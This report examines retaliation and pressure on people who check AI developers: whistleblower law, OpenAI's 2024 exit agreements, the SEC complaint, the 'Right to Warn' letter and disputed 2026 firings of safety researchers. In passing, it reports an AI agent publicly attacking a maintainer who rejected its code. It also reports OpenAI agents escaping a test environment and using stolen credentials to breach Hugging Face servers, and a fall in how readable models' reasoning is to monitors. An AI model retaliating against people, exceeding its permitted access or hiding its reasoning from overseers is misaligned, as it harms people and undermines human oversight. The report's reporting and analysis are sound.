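# Protecting people who audit, test and report on AI from retaliation and pressure

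## Who checks AI developers, and how they can be punished or pressed

Most of what outsiders know about the most capable AI models comes from the companies that train them, known as frontier developers. The rest comes through an accountability chain of employees, testers, auditors, incident reporters and officials, who pass facts about an AI system to somebody able to act on them. Many of these people depend on the company they check. It may pay their salary, give them access to its models or hold them to a contract, and it can use any of these against them if it dislikes what they report.

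In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three senior academics and policy researchers for advice on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which followed, takes no side on any particular bill. It recommends "trust but verify", in which developers disclose what they do and other people check the disclosures. To show how little the major developers disclose, it cites a 2024 index of their openness, on which they scored an average of 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. Bommasani and colleagues argue that fuller disclosure would still not be enough, because developers can disclose only what they know, and they cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology by themselves.

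### Four roles

Employees who report know what the company decided and what warnings came before the decision. They can see whether a team skipped a step in the company's own safety policy before a release, how well the company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and what an unreleased model can do. Outsiders see little of this unless the developer chooses to show them.

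Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, sometimes before release and with access the public lacks. An evaluator that has worked with several developers can compare them, which no employee of one company can do. Some evaluators are contracted by the developer, and Bommasani and colleagues distinguish these from third parties with no commercial tie. They want the public to know how much time and access an evaluator had, whether the developer paid for the work, and what the evaluator may not disclose.

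Independent red-teamers deliberately try to make an AI system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. They usually have no arrangement with the developer, and they use ordinary user accounts or models that anyone can download. They learn how a system fails when it is used by people the developer did not pick. Thousands of people do this work, far more than any company employs for it, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats those of others.

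Incident reporters are users, businesses or bystanders who see a harm or a near miss in real use and report it to the company, a regulator or a public database. Their reports describe what happens after release, which developers' own disclosures cover least. These reports can also reveal dangers that no regulator thought to list in advance.

### Where pressure comes from

The developer has the most ways to punish or press the people who check it. It can dismiss an employee, withhold equity (shares or similar rights that the employee earns over several years as part of their pay), or enforce a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids revealing specified confidential information. A non-disparagement clause also forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism is true and reveals no secret. Where an employee's visa depends on the job, dismissal can also end their right to stay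 in the country.

Developers put pressure on outside testers mainly by cutting off their access or taking them to court. Terms of service often prohibit safety research, according to Bommasani and colleagues, so a tester who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit for having looked for it. The threat can deter testers even if the company never carries it out.

Pressure can also come from members of the public. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes police records of several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026 a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was going to be killed. Five days earlier, somebody had tried to firebomb the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect in that attack pleaded not guilty. These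 threats came from hostility to AI companies, and the report doesn't link them to anyone's safety reporting. But a safety researcher or evaluator named in a public document is as easy to find as an executive and usually has less protection.

Retaliation can also come from AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh recounts how an agent publicly attacked him after he rejected its code.

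The table sets the means against the roles. "Indirect" means that the blow falls on the person's organisation first.

| Means | Employee | Outside or contracted evaluator | Independent red-teamer | Incident reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Yes | Indirect, through a lost contract | No | Only if the reporter's own employer objects |
| Lost equity | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Contract terms | Employment and exit agreements | Access agreements | Terms of service | Terms of service |
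| Lost access | Yes | Yes | Account ban | Account ban |
| Lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blacklisting | Yes | Yes | Yes, for jobs in the field | Rarely |
| Visa dependence | Yes | Indirect | Rarely | Rarely |
| Harassment and threats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The employee's column has the most entries, and most whistleblower law is written with employees in mind. Bommasani and colleagues leave open whether such law should also cover contractors. Wider coverage would bring more information to light, but companies would have to set up new reporting channels and legal arrangements for people who are not on their staff.

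### Retaliation, pressure and chilling effect

Retaliation is harm done to a person because that person reported, tested or criticised. Disciplining an employee for breaching security is not retaliation just because the employee had also complained about safety. A useful comparison is a colleague who committed the same breach but had never complained. If the company would have treated that colleague the same way, the penalty is ordinary discipline. If it would have given the colleague only a reminder, the complaint explains at least part of the penalty.

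Pressure is any threat, inducement or dependence that could distort what a person reports, whether or not harm follows. An evaluator who softens a finding because the developer might refuse access next time is under pressure, even if nobody at the developer raised the subject. Confidentiality rules can avoid creating pressure if they name the secrets they cover, apply to everyone and leave people free to report to the board or a regulator. A rule so broad that everybody breaks it creates pressure because the company can choose whom to punish.

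A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they saw someone else punished. It depends on what colleagues believe about the punishment, so even proper discipline can produce one if the company does not explain its reasons. Silence after a firing therefore does not prove that the firing was retaliation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 said they feared a chilling effect, while OpenAI denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out.

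### A dismissal with two plausible motives

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard these definitions can be to apply. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, until the company fired him in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the news in the technology publication The Information, cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what they were alleged to have leaked.

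Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. Sharing documents this way was common at OpenAI at the time, he said. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, a timeline he considered already public.

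Aschenbrenner had also clashed with OpenAI earlier, over a memo he wrote arguing that its security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so. By his account, when OpenAI fired him, it told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than giving him another warning.

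If OpenAI did say this, the case for retaliation is strong. Some whistleblower laws use a contributing-factor test, which requires the employee to show only that the report played some part in the employer's decision, and the remark would go a long way towards meeting it. But the only account is Aschenbrenner's, and OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A company with valuable secrets also has good reason to care about employees sending documents to outsiders, even documents that look harmless. Aschenbrenner conceded that he had sometimes been undiplomatic and that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him. He also said that a lawyer had questioned him about his loyalty and about what he did during the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, which suggests a further motive other than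 security or revenge for a report. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who sent similar documents to outsiders in the same months, but that is not public.

### A simple model of the decision to report

A person deciding whether to report faces a gamble, and a short formula captures its main parts. The person reports if

B > p × L + c

where B is the expected benefit of reporting, p the probability of retaliation, L the loss that nobody would make good, and c the cost of reporting itself, such as lawyers' fees, time and strain. The benefit need not be money. It is the chance that somebody acts on the report, multiplied by what a successful report is worth to the person, plus any reward the person can expect.

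The quantities in the formula correspond to worries that real whistleblowers have had. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in 40% to 80% of the cases. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, 43% to 57% suffered harm to their careers, and four received death threats. The ranges reflect cases where the facts are unknown. These rates are a poor guide to p for an ordinary employee because the sample contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded and excludes people who stayed silent.

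This example applies the formula to invented figures. An employee earns $300,000 a year and holds $1,200,000 in unvested equity, which she would lose if she left now. If the company fires her, she expects to lose the equity and go a year without pay, so L is $1,500,000. She puts the chance of retaliation at 40% and the cost of reporting at $50,000, so the right-hand side is 0.4 × $1,500,000 + $50,000, or $650,000. She would give up $800,000 to see the danger fixed and thinks a report has a 50% chance of achieving that, so B is $400,000. She stays silent because B is less than $650,000.

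| Protection (invented figures) | Term it changes | B | p × L + c | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $400,000 | $650,000 | No |
| Anonymous channel cuts the risk of retaliation to 10% | p | $400,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Law certain to restore lost salary, but not equity | L | $400,000 | $530,000 | No |
| Law that restores both, with an even chance of winning | L | $400,000 | $350,000 | Yes |
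| Free legal advice cuts the cost of reporting to $10,000 | c | $400,000 | $610,000 | No |
| Office with a duty to investigate raises the chance of action to 90% | B | $720,000 | $650,000 | Yes |
| 30% chance of a reward worth $1,000,000 | B | $700,000 | $650,000 | Yes |

A law that restores only salary would leave most of her loss uncovered, because four fifths of what she stands to lose is equity. If she depended on a visa and leaving the country would cost her another $500,000, the right-hand side would rise to $850,000. Beri and Baker suggest offering foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to people who help law enforcement. This would reduce L. The chilling effect raises p, her estimate of the risk. If she watches a colleague lose his job and raises that estimate to 70%, the right-hand side becomes $1,100,000, although nothing about her own case has changed.

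The weakest part of the model is that it measures conscience in dollars. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the sample appeared to act partly for moral reasons, and financial incentives played a role in only 27% of cases, though rewards were rarely on offer. Still, the formula helps identify whose decisions protection can change. With no protection, this employee would report only if fixing the danger were worth more than $1,300,000 to her. The anonymous channel lowers that figure to $400,000. People with very strong convictions would report either way, so the protections can only change what others do.

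### Why AI differs from older industries

Few companies train frontier models, and their staff know one another. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the people running the models at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic go to the same parties. An accountant who reports fraud can look for work at thousands of other firms, but a specialist in training the largest models has only a handful of possible employers, so a bad word from one of them can raise L a great deal. Equity raises L further. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million when he left, but he turned it down because he did not want to sign the attached agreement.

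Whistleblower law also fits AI less well. The most common wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample was fraud, which is illegal everywhere. Many existing whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, but a developer could release a dangerous model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any statute. Bommasani and colleagues give this example and suggest that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk as well. Rewards are limited in the same way. American financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, so a similar scheme for AI would pay nothing when no law was broken.

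Finally, the evidence is often secret. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article from around 2019, Katyal argued that companies' property rights in their algorithms shield them from scrutiny, and proposed whistleblower protection as one remedy. An employee's proof that a model is dangerous may consist of test results, internal messages or details of how the model works. The company can fairly call all of these confidential, and some could help an attacker. The company can then use the document that supports the employee's warning as grounds for dismissal.

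## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the right to criticise a former employer

Until May 2024 OpenAI gave departing employees an exit agreement like the one Aschenbrenner refused. Outsiders learned its terms on 17 May from a Vox article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen a copy. The agreement combined an NDA with a non-disparagement clause that lasted for life. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a commentary on the affair, quotes Piper's finding that even admitting the NDA existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned. Piper, as quoted by Futurism, wrote that this was probably worth millions of dollars for a typical leaver.

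OpenAI also set deadlines for signing. In a separation letter that Hasnain quotes from Piper's second article, the company told departing employees to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. Piper found two cases in which the documents expired after seven days, which is little time to find a lawyer and understand a complex contract.

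Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the company's exit agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise it. He wrote that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Kevin Roose of The New York Times valued the equity at about $1.7 million. Kokotajlo kept it because OpenAI's later reversal also covered people who had refused to sign.

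### What OpenAI withdrew

The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said he had not known about it, and apologised. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

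Leaked documents then cast doubt on both accounts. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk, and Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. The declaration accompanied a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers, but not that he had read the passage on equity. Kwon's account is harder to accept, because the letter he signed stated the condition in plain language.

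On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. The company also released "a majority" of them from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Outsiders could not easily check how many people remained bound, because anyone still under the original terms could not admit that the agreement existed. On 31 July OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees.

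OpenAI could still, in principle, use equity as a threat by excluding critics from sales of its equity. It was a private company, so employees could sell their units only when it arranged a sale. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI had promised former employees the same access to these sales as current staff.

### How a clause tied to equity silences people

The clause works in these steps:

1. An employee's units vest. Normally she would then keep them whatever she did next.
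2. When she resigns, the company makes her signature a condition of keeping them. She gains nothing new by signing and only avoids losing what she has already earned.
3. After she signs, any public criticism gives the company grounds to cancel the units.
4. The company does not need to sue her. To enforce an ordinary promise of silence it would have to go to court, which would draw attention to the criticism. Here it can cancel the units in its own records and leave her to pay for a lawsuit to recover them.
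5. She may have to hold the units for years before she can sell them, and the threat lasts as long as she holds them.

In the simple model of the decision to report, the clause creates a large possible loss L even for people who have already left and have no salary to lose. For someone with equity worth $1.7 million, a 5% chance of cancellation after a single critical remark is an expected loss of $85,000. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's units, and nobody has shown otherwise. But Kokotajlo believed the threat, and it could keep people quiet as long as they believed it.

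A non-disparagement clause restricts more speech than an NDA because it covers opinions and public facts. A former employee bound only by an NDA can tell a newspaper that the company's published safety plan is too weak, or that she resigned because she had lost confidence in the management. A non-disparagement clause forbids both statements but allows praise, so the public hears only from former employees who are content. If the agreement is secret, the public cannot allow for this bias. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, similarly argues that current employees' praise means little if praise is all they may offer in public.

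Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since June, and would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns. He also said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. This was a smaller admission than OpenAI's, because nobody stood to lose pay they had already earned, but Anthropic disclosed the terms only after a LessWrong user had alleged that such agreements existed.

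### The complaint to the SEC

In 2024 one or more current or former OpenAI employees filed a formal complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that a 1 July letter to the SEC's chairman followed up on the complaint to ensure a vigorous and immediate investigation. The Washington Post published the letter on 13 July.

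The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. Under this rule nobody may impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, and enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The rule also covers private companies, as Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) points out, which mattered because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. The whistleblowers alleged four violations:

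- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret the agreements that contained these terms.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

Two earlier cases show how the SEC applies the rule. In 2015 it penalised KBR, an engineering and defence contractor, for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to sign a confidentiality statement, which warned that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. KBR had drafted the statement before the Dodd-Frank Act, and the SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from coming forward. KBR still paid $130,000 and agreed to tell employees who had signed that they needed no permission to approach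 the government. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that required clients to keep their settlements confidential.

The KBR case weakens two defences OpenAI might have raised, namely that it never enforced the clauses and that it had already corrected them. OpenAI told The Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make disclosures that the law shields, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. But a general policy does not settle what happens when a signed contract contradicts it.

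No SEC case against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action*, 2024). The agency may have investigated and found nothing, accepted informal changes or never opened an inquiry.

A penalty would also have had limited reach. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) describes the rule as protecting communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. It covers an employee who tells the SEC that her company misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who tells a newspaper that the model is dangerous. A company could therefore satisfy the rule by adding an exception for the SEC and keep the rest of a lifelong ban on criticism.

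The complaint had a more visible effect in Congress. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and for every request employees had made since 2023 for permission to inform federal authorities. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) asked about the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI said it had introduced in March 2024. They wanted to know how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board and whether the company had punished anyone who used it. They also asked whether the employee handbook, which prohibited retaliation, or the employment contract took precedence if the two conflicted.

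### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, although the company had released most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses less than two weeks earlier. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

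The letter's signatories asked companies to commit to four principles, each allowing more sensitive information to reach the public than the one before. The middle column of the table follows Saunders, one of the signatories.

| What the company would promise | Information concerned | Who could hear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No contract against criticism about risks, and no threat to vested equity because of it | Opinions and public facts | Anyone |
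| 2. A verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns | Confidential information | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation |
| 3. A culture of open criticism | Confidential information, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The public as well |
| 4. No retaliation for going public after other processes have failed | Any confidential information that bears on the concern, with no unnecessary disclosure | The public |

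One objection to open disclosure is that it would expose trade secrets and security details, which could help competitors copy a training method or thieves find weaknesses in how a company guards its model weights. Hilton and colleagues accepted part of this objection. Their third principle excludes trade secrets, and they agreed that employees should first use the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Saunders gives the example of an employee who reports a concern internally, waits out a 30-day deadline without an answer and then tells a reporter no more than is necessary. The principles would not protect an employee who ignored a working process and published intellectual property in an angry post. Saunders also argues that companies define "confidential" far too broadly. The label covers, for instance, internal remarks showing that a company does not care about fairness, which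 would not help anyone copy its technology.

This reply is stronger on trade secrets than on security. Saunders defines a trade secret as information that would help another organisation replicate a system. A description of weak security around the model weights does not clearly fit that definition, yet it could do more damage than a leaked training method. Under the fourth principle, employees must judge what is safe to publish if the company has no adequate anonymous process. They must also decide whether a process has failed, and they may be wrong. Saunders concedes that the principles are not fully precise and would need more detail in practice. The objection does not apply to the first principle, since criticism that reveals nothing confidential cannot expose a secret.

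### Published policies on raising concerns

An anonymous process is of little use if employees don't trust it. Saunders describes a bad one, in which a hotline connects callers to a single board member who can identify them and has reason to keep embarrassing concerns quiet. If a company publishes its policy, lawyers and prospective employees can check for such faults before anyone relies on it.

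OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was still the only major developer to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI also had the worst record on exit agreements, and the resulting scandal most likely explains its openness. Publishing a policy does not show how well it works, and the numbers that Warren and Trahan requested would be better evidence. California law now limits how far frontier developers can silence employees, and members of Congress have proposed a federal act.

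### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He warned that people in the industry sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported 169 million views within five days.

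In an interview with Axios, Coxon said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), the article based on the interview, calls him a whistleblower, but he warned about where the industry was heading and did not reveal hidden misconduct.

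Coxon gave up equity he had not yet earned, which is normal when leaving early, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose equity that was already his. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI when he publicly accused it of acting irresponsibly, and under the old kind of exit agreement he could have lost all of it for doing so. He has not said what he signed when he left either company, and press reports do not mention an NDA or a non-disparagement clause. He probably has some duty of confidentiality, as is standard in the industry, but his warning did not require him to reveal any secrets.

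No report describes any reprisal by Anthropic or harassment of Coxon. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because people often keep threats private and Coxon did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment. Anthropic's public reaction was mild. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (paddo). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, another current employee, also agreed in public (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

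Hubinger and Marks used their names, which is notable because current OpenAI employees had signed the 2024 letter anonymously. But Anthropic has long warned of catastrophic risk itself, so it had little reason to punish people for repeating the warning. An employee who accused it of breaking a specific safety commitment would be a much harder test of its tolerance for criticism.

Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, and Anthropic was sending the head of its Frontier Red Team. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A warning like Coxon's would not qualify for a share because it alleged no violation.

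## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

About three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic by choice, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they followed the rules as they understood them, and that the company punished them for putting safety first and working closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI gave no specifics when it announced the dismissals or when it defended them a week later.

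### The three researchers and their outside contacts

Much of the dispute goes back to an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment. ABC News reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI then let two outside organisations examine its internal records of the attack: METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

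Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI during that investigation. He also studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. Safety staff can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak had worked on finding out why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models.

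In 2023 Balesni helped found Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies misaligned AI. At OpenAI he tested models for misalignment and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He also led work with other companies on joint commitments to keep models monitorable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI.

Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She helped run its programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. A petition called Pacing the Frontier made the term popular in July 2026, and 394 OpenAI employees signed it.

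Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave these details of their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they published after their dismissal.

### From a press leak to three dismissals

On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra. The technique reportedly improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source.

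That month OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Some of the chats used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time. Free Press Journal reports that only some of the three had messaged Greenblatt on Signal, while *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes such chats without excluding any of the three.

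The researchers also criticised the industry publicly in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) collects some of their posts on X. On 10 September Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. Wang warned that racing towards AI that improves itself was dangerous. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, similar to employees' access.

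On 1 October, 19 days after that promise, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three people who "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October, the researchers published their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at the company. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

### Two accounts of each dismissal

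In its public statements, OpenAI treats the three researchers as a group. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The reasons it gave each researcher privately are known only from the researchers' posts on X. The table combines those posts with their letter.

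| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood. |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
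| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He worked in discussion with board members and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing materials. He never shared the company's intellectual property. |

Some of the facts are undisputed. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers, citing how they handled information rather than their job performance. Wang accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen, and Korbak's job included talking to METR.

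The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI's rules were clear, whether anyone broke them and why the company chose dismissal. The researchers also deny that they were The Information's source, although OpenAI's public statements do not accuse them of that. They argue that they had no motive because the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit designs that cannot be monitored. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but a person worried about such designs might have hoped publicity would stop them. The stronger point in the researchers' favour is that OpenAI has published no evidence linking them to the article.

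OpenAI has not publicly identified the policies, the information or the recipients. Press reports differ on what the information concerned. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, whereas the later account of the Signal chats refers to model designs.

It is also unclear how much the contact with METR mattered. The Straits Times, reporting on OpenAI's first statement, included work with an outside evaluator among the alleged violations. A week later, OpenAI said that each researcher had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports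 that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. These statements can all be true, but they leave open whether contact with METR was the main charge, a minor one or no part of the case.

### Retaliation, security enforcement or unclear rules

The argument that OpenAI retaliated rests mainly on the timing of the dismissals and on what the researchers had been doing. They had publicly criticised the industry only weeks earlier. Inside OpenAI, they had campaigned to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). Two of them had worked on an investigation whose published report revealed the scale of an embarrassing attack. Balesni, who calls the official explanation a pretext, says that in his last call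 with OpenAI the company named his contact with safety organisations as the reason it no longer trusted him.

But public criticism alone is a weak explanation, because hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the pacing petition and Korbak had praised the company for tolerating his complaints. If OpenAI did retaliate, a more likely motive is that Korbak and Balesni had helped outsiders see into the company. That motive fits Wang less well, because she does not appear to have worked with METR. Her prominence in the pacing debate might have made her a target, but no published evidence shows that it did.

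OpenAI also had ordinary security reasons to investigate. A competitor could profit from details of a new model design, and one of the company's secrets had just appeared in the press. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which would have made any company more suspicious. OpenAI had also fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 over a document he sent to outside researchers, so its staff had reason to know that sharing documents without clear permission could lead to dismissal.

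The disappearing messages are hard to interpret. A person passing on secrets would want to delete the evidence, but many people use the setting for privacy, and safety researchers discussing delicate negotiations between companies might have good reason to. An investigator who finds such a chat learns that two people talked but not what they said, and the deleted messages could have cleared the researchers. A company could reasonably forbid disappearing messages for work, so a fair judgment would depend on whether OpenAI had such a rule and enforced it against other staff.

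Ordinary enforcement is a less convincing explanation for Wang's dismissal than for the other two, at least on the facts she gives. An employee who opens an email by accident, reports it at once and has already asked IT to close the access would normally expect a warning at most. OpenAI claims there were repeated violations, so it may have other evidence against her, but it has not described that evidence. Wang says the reasons she heard do not make sense.

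The letter most strongly supports the possibility that the rules were unclear or changing. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making policy for it as events unfolded. They also wrote that employees could not know what was allowed if conduct that was normal one month led to dismissal the next. Both sides could be honest if Korbak shared something in August that everyone around him considered necessary and a security team judged it a breach in September.

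OpenAI's reply gives this explanation some unintended support. The company said its policies were clear, but also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, one of which was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Still, unclear rules on outside contacts would not explain Wang's dismissal over an email account. They also would not excuse someone who sent design details to an outsider, since no reasonable employee would have thought that acceptable.

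More than one explanation could be true at the same time. A company can discover a real breach and then choose dismissal over a warning because it finds the employee troublesome. Vague rules make this easier. The table lists the evidence to expect from records and witnesses under each explanation.

| Evidence | Retaliation | Ordinary enforcement | Unclear or changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules on outside contacts in August and September 2026 | Rules that managers had seldom applied before | Specific rules that plainly forbade what the three did | Drafts, gaps or conflicting instructions |
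| Treatment of other staff who did the same things | Milder for people who had not criticised the company or helped outsiders | The same | Different from one manager to the next |
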